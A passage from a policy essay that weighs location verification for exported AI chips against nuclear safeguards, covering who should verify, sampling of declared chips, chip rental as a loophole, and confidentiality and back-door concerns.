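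However, countries can also consent to verification when they buy the technology, as they did with reactors in the 1960s. In *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that buyers might gain more access to chips. Without verification, it says, the United States must either block sales to whole regions, which pushes customers towards Chinese suppliers, or tolerate smuggling. If the United States could verify where chips were, it could sell more of them to more countries.

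That would be a real bargain only if BIS kept its side. In November 2026 it instead required buyers in Malaysia and four other countries to get licences on top of Nvidia's new monitoring. If a rule guaranteed a licence within a fixed time to companies with a clean record of verified declarations, they would have a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on goodwill.

As a further concession, American data centres could file the same records as foreign ones. The nuclear-weapon states did something similar when they offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. Baker recounts that other countries had feared inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the offer reportedly did a great deal to ease that fear. Filing the same records would answer part of the complaint about fairness and help account for chips that smugglers buy in the United States.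 American companies would dislike the extra work, and Congress has shown no sign of asking them to do it.

Unlike a treaty obligation, consent through purchase lasts only while the buyer wants something from the seller. A company that plans to switch to Huawei has little reason to keep answering BIS's questions about the Nvidia chips it already owns.

### Who should do the checking

The IAEA does not sell uranium, so it loses no income when it reports a shortfall. Nvidia sells the chips, installs their keys and runs Fleet Intelligence. If the tool reveals that a customer is smuggling, Nvidia may lose that customer's next order. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Nvidia also has reasons to look for smuggling, including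 the risk of prosecution and the loss of its own licences, but an auditor with the same mixed motives would not be allowed to certify a bank's accounts.

| Possible verifier | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Knows the hardware and already runs a tool | May lose sales if it finds smuggling |
| BIS | Has no customers to lose and can refuse licences | Has few officers abroad, and its government has its own interest in the result |
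| Accredited auditors | Can hire local staff in many countries | May go easy on the owners who pay them |
| International body | Could be more acceptable to foreign governments | Does not exist and would need their agreement |

Baker and colleagues leave open which organisation should do the verification. They note that in nuclear arms control, the IAEA inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. American inspectors in the Soviet Union were not neutral, but they were useful to their own government because they could see the missiles for themselves.

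BIS is in a similar position. To decide whether to approve the next shipment, it needs evidence that neither the owner nor the seller can alter, and it can get some of that by using its own servers to time the chips' signed replies. It does not need China to agree that the evidence is good. But if BIS wants Malaysia to prosecute a smuggler, or other chip-making countries to stop supplying one, their governments have to believe its findings. An accusation based on an American agency's secret data may not persuade them.

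Accredited auditors could make the visits that BIS lacks the staff for. Hatz finds a similar division of work in proposals for regulating AI developers, where private auditors work under public oversight and a public body runs the most safety-critical tests itself. The conflict of interest would be worst if each chip owner chose and paid its own auditor. BIS could instead charge every owner a fee and assign the auditors itself.

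BIS could also repeat some of the auditors' inspections. If an auditor falsifies 20 reports out of 100 and BIS repeats 10 of the inspections at random, it has about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the falsified ones. The second visit would have to follow quickly, before the owner could bring the missing chips back.

An international body would be the best choice for an agreement that included China, but the worst for starting checks next year. BIS and assigned auditors could start under American rules, and an international body might later adopt their methods, much as IAEA inspections replaced national inspections of exported reactors.

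### Silent chips in large numbers

In their technical objection, Afina and Lewis contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need special materials that produce unique signatures and that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. They argue that AI is essentially software, which would be very difficult or impossible to contain. Chips are hardware, but they don't leave such traces either.

The number of chips seems to make this problem worse. Nuclear material under IAEA safeguards is held at 1,367 facilities and other locations, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's AI computing power equaled that of roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025.

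The replies differ for declared and undeclared chips. For declared chips, the large total is less of a problem than it looks, because inspectors can sample. Suppose all 20 million were declared H100s and 3,200 were missing, enough to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 90 days. A random check of about 14,400 chips would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing ones. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, so a check of this size would be a large but plausible job.

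Baker reached a similar conclusion with deliberately pessimistic figures. Even if the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 a year if a serious violation took 100,000 chips, or 580,000 a year if it took 10,000. Baker estimated the IAEA's workload at about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year, and called all these figures extremely rough.

Serial numbers and signed replies also make declared chips easier to check than most uranium. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes of location verification exist even for the H100. If Nvidia offered one to its customers, it might become possible to check many of the older chips that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest.

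The objection holds for undeclared chips, because a verifier would have to find them mainly through production records. Baker points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium. That concentration helps with chips made from now on, but it does little for the hundreds of thousands already smuggled, and the advantage will shrink if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

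PRCP, a research centre in Prague, objects that the threshold for a significant quantity of computing power would always be changing (PRCP 2024). This makes it harder to choose a sample size, but it does not affect whether a particular chip is where its owner says it is.

### Location without purpose

Someone who wants to make a bomb from safeguarded plutonium has to remove it from storage and process it, so as long as inspectors find it all in place, none of it is in a weapon. A chip can do forbidden work without leaving its rack, so finding it in place does not show that it hasn't been used for such work.

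In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, argues that knowing where a chip is doesn't establish who controls it or how it is used. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer also warns that tracking would burden honest companies while smugglers found ways around it. Hoefer would rather have Congress pay for better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services.

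Renting makes the objection much more serious. A laboratory that wanted 3,200 H100s for 90 days would need about 6.9 million chip-hours. Renting them at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour would cost around $14 million, whereas buying the chips at $30,000 each would cost $96 million before any smuggler's fee. The laboratory would not have to smuggle anything, and every chip would pass its location test. Better location checks could therefore push some users from smuggling to renting.

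That would still be useful to BIS. A cloud provider can close a customer's account at once, but nobody can recall a server that has reached Shenzhen. The provider also has a contract, payments and records of how many chips the customer rented and when it used them. It could declare its large customers as well as its chips, and a verifier could compare that list with bank payments and company registers. A customer in Beijing could hide behind a company in Singapore, as buyers of smuggled chips do, so the checks on ownership would need to be as thorough as those on hardware. Hoefer's proposals would work better alongside location checks than in place of them, since a provider that has secretly shipped its chips abroad would declare a false list of customers.

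Nuclear inspectors look at how a reactor has run as well as what it contains, and Baker and colleagues propose something similar for data centres. Trusted computers would rerun parts of the declared work to check that it was what the owner claimed. Power meters and other sensors would help estimate whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done.

Inspectors could count chips exactly, as they do fuel assemblies, but they would have to estimate the chips' work, as they do the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the sensors could estimate that total only to within 10 per cent, an owner might hide 10²⁴ operations a month, and after ten months the hidden work would equal the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

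Even a verifier that discovered a hidden training run might do so too late. Hatz notes that a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel, because its developer can release it for anyone to copy. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can put it back under seal, but finding the chips that trained a forbidden model does not recover the model.

### Confidentiality and fears of a back door

Nuclear plant owners also worried that inspections would enable spying. Baker reports that states feared inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and that Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure. Officials escort inspectors through a plant and examine the inspectors' equipment when it arrives in the country. In US–Russian inspections, each side put soft covers over the tops of its missiles so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design.

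In a 1998 history that Baker quotes, the IAEA said that since 1970 there had been no substantiated case of anyone disclosing safeguards information without permission, and no complaint from an inspected government. This is the agency's own account and it is old, and Iran has since objected that its enemies could use inspection data to choose targets. Still, nearly three decades without a proven leak is good evidence that inspectors can handle commercial secrets responsibly.

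A chip owner might reasonably doubt that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be as neutral as the IAEA. The IAEA's staff come from many countries, and the agency has no companies of its own to favour. BIS is part of a government that promotes American technology and competes with other governments for influence. A Malaysian provider that gave BIS its customer list would be giving it to a government with those interests.

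Many customers also fear that the technology could become a back door (a hidden way into a system) or a kill switch (a way to disable a device remotely). Nvidia has said that it wants neither in its chips. Opponents of the Chip Security Act compare it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for police to read messages, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Security experts protested that the device would weaken everyone's encryption, and the government abandoned it.

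The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location ping does not read data, slow a chip down or switch it off. It would show only that a chip was within about 50 miles of a given place, which is less revealing than the power and temperature data that operators already collect. This is right for a ping that works as designed. But the group overstates the bill's protections when it says that the bill forbids back doors, kill switches and spyware. The sentence it quotes only bars reading the act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not stop a company from adding one voluntarily, and it does not mention spying.

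To reassure customers about surveillance, the group also says that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That protects customers from BIS by making Nvidia the judge of its own sales, a conflict of interest the group criticizes elsewhere. A compromise would be to give BIS or an assigned auditor each chip's identity, the time of its reply and the distance limit, which are enough to test a declared location, but nothing about temperature, power or workload.

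A list of every chip's location would itself be sensitive. Hoefer warns that tracking could reveal the locations of important sites. Baker answers that nearly all states disclosed their nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The largest data centres are already visible from space. A smaller company has more to lose from a leak, because thieves might not otherwise know that a plain warehouse holds $50 million of chips.

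Confidentiality becomes much harder to protect if the verifier also wants to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare their trained models, data and training code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. They propose protecting these with Confidential Computing, hardware features that isolate a program from everyone, including the computer's owner. Both sides would examine a test program in advance, the company would feed it encrypted information, and the verifier would receive only a signed result such as "pass" or "fail".

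The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, running safety tests on a model confidentially. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology. A successful attack could expose a company's model to theft, or let the company forge the result that the verifier receives.
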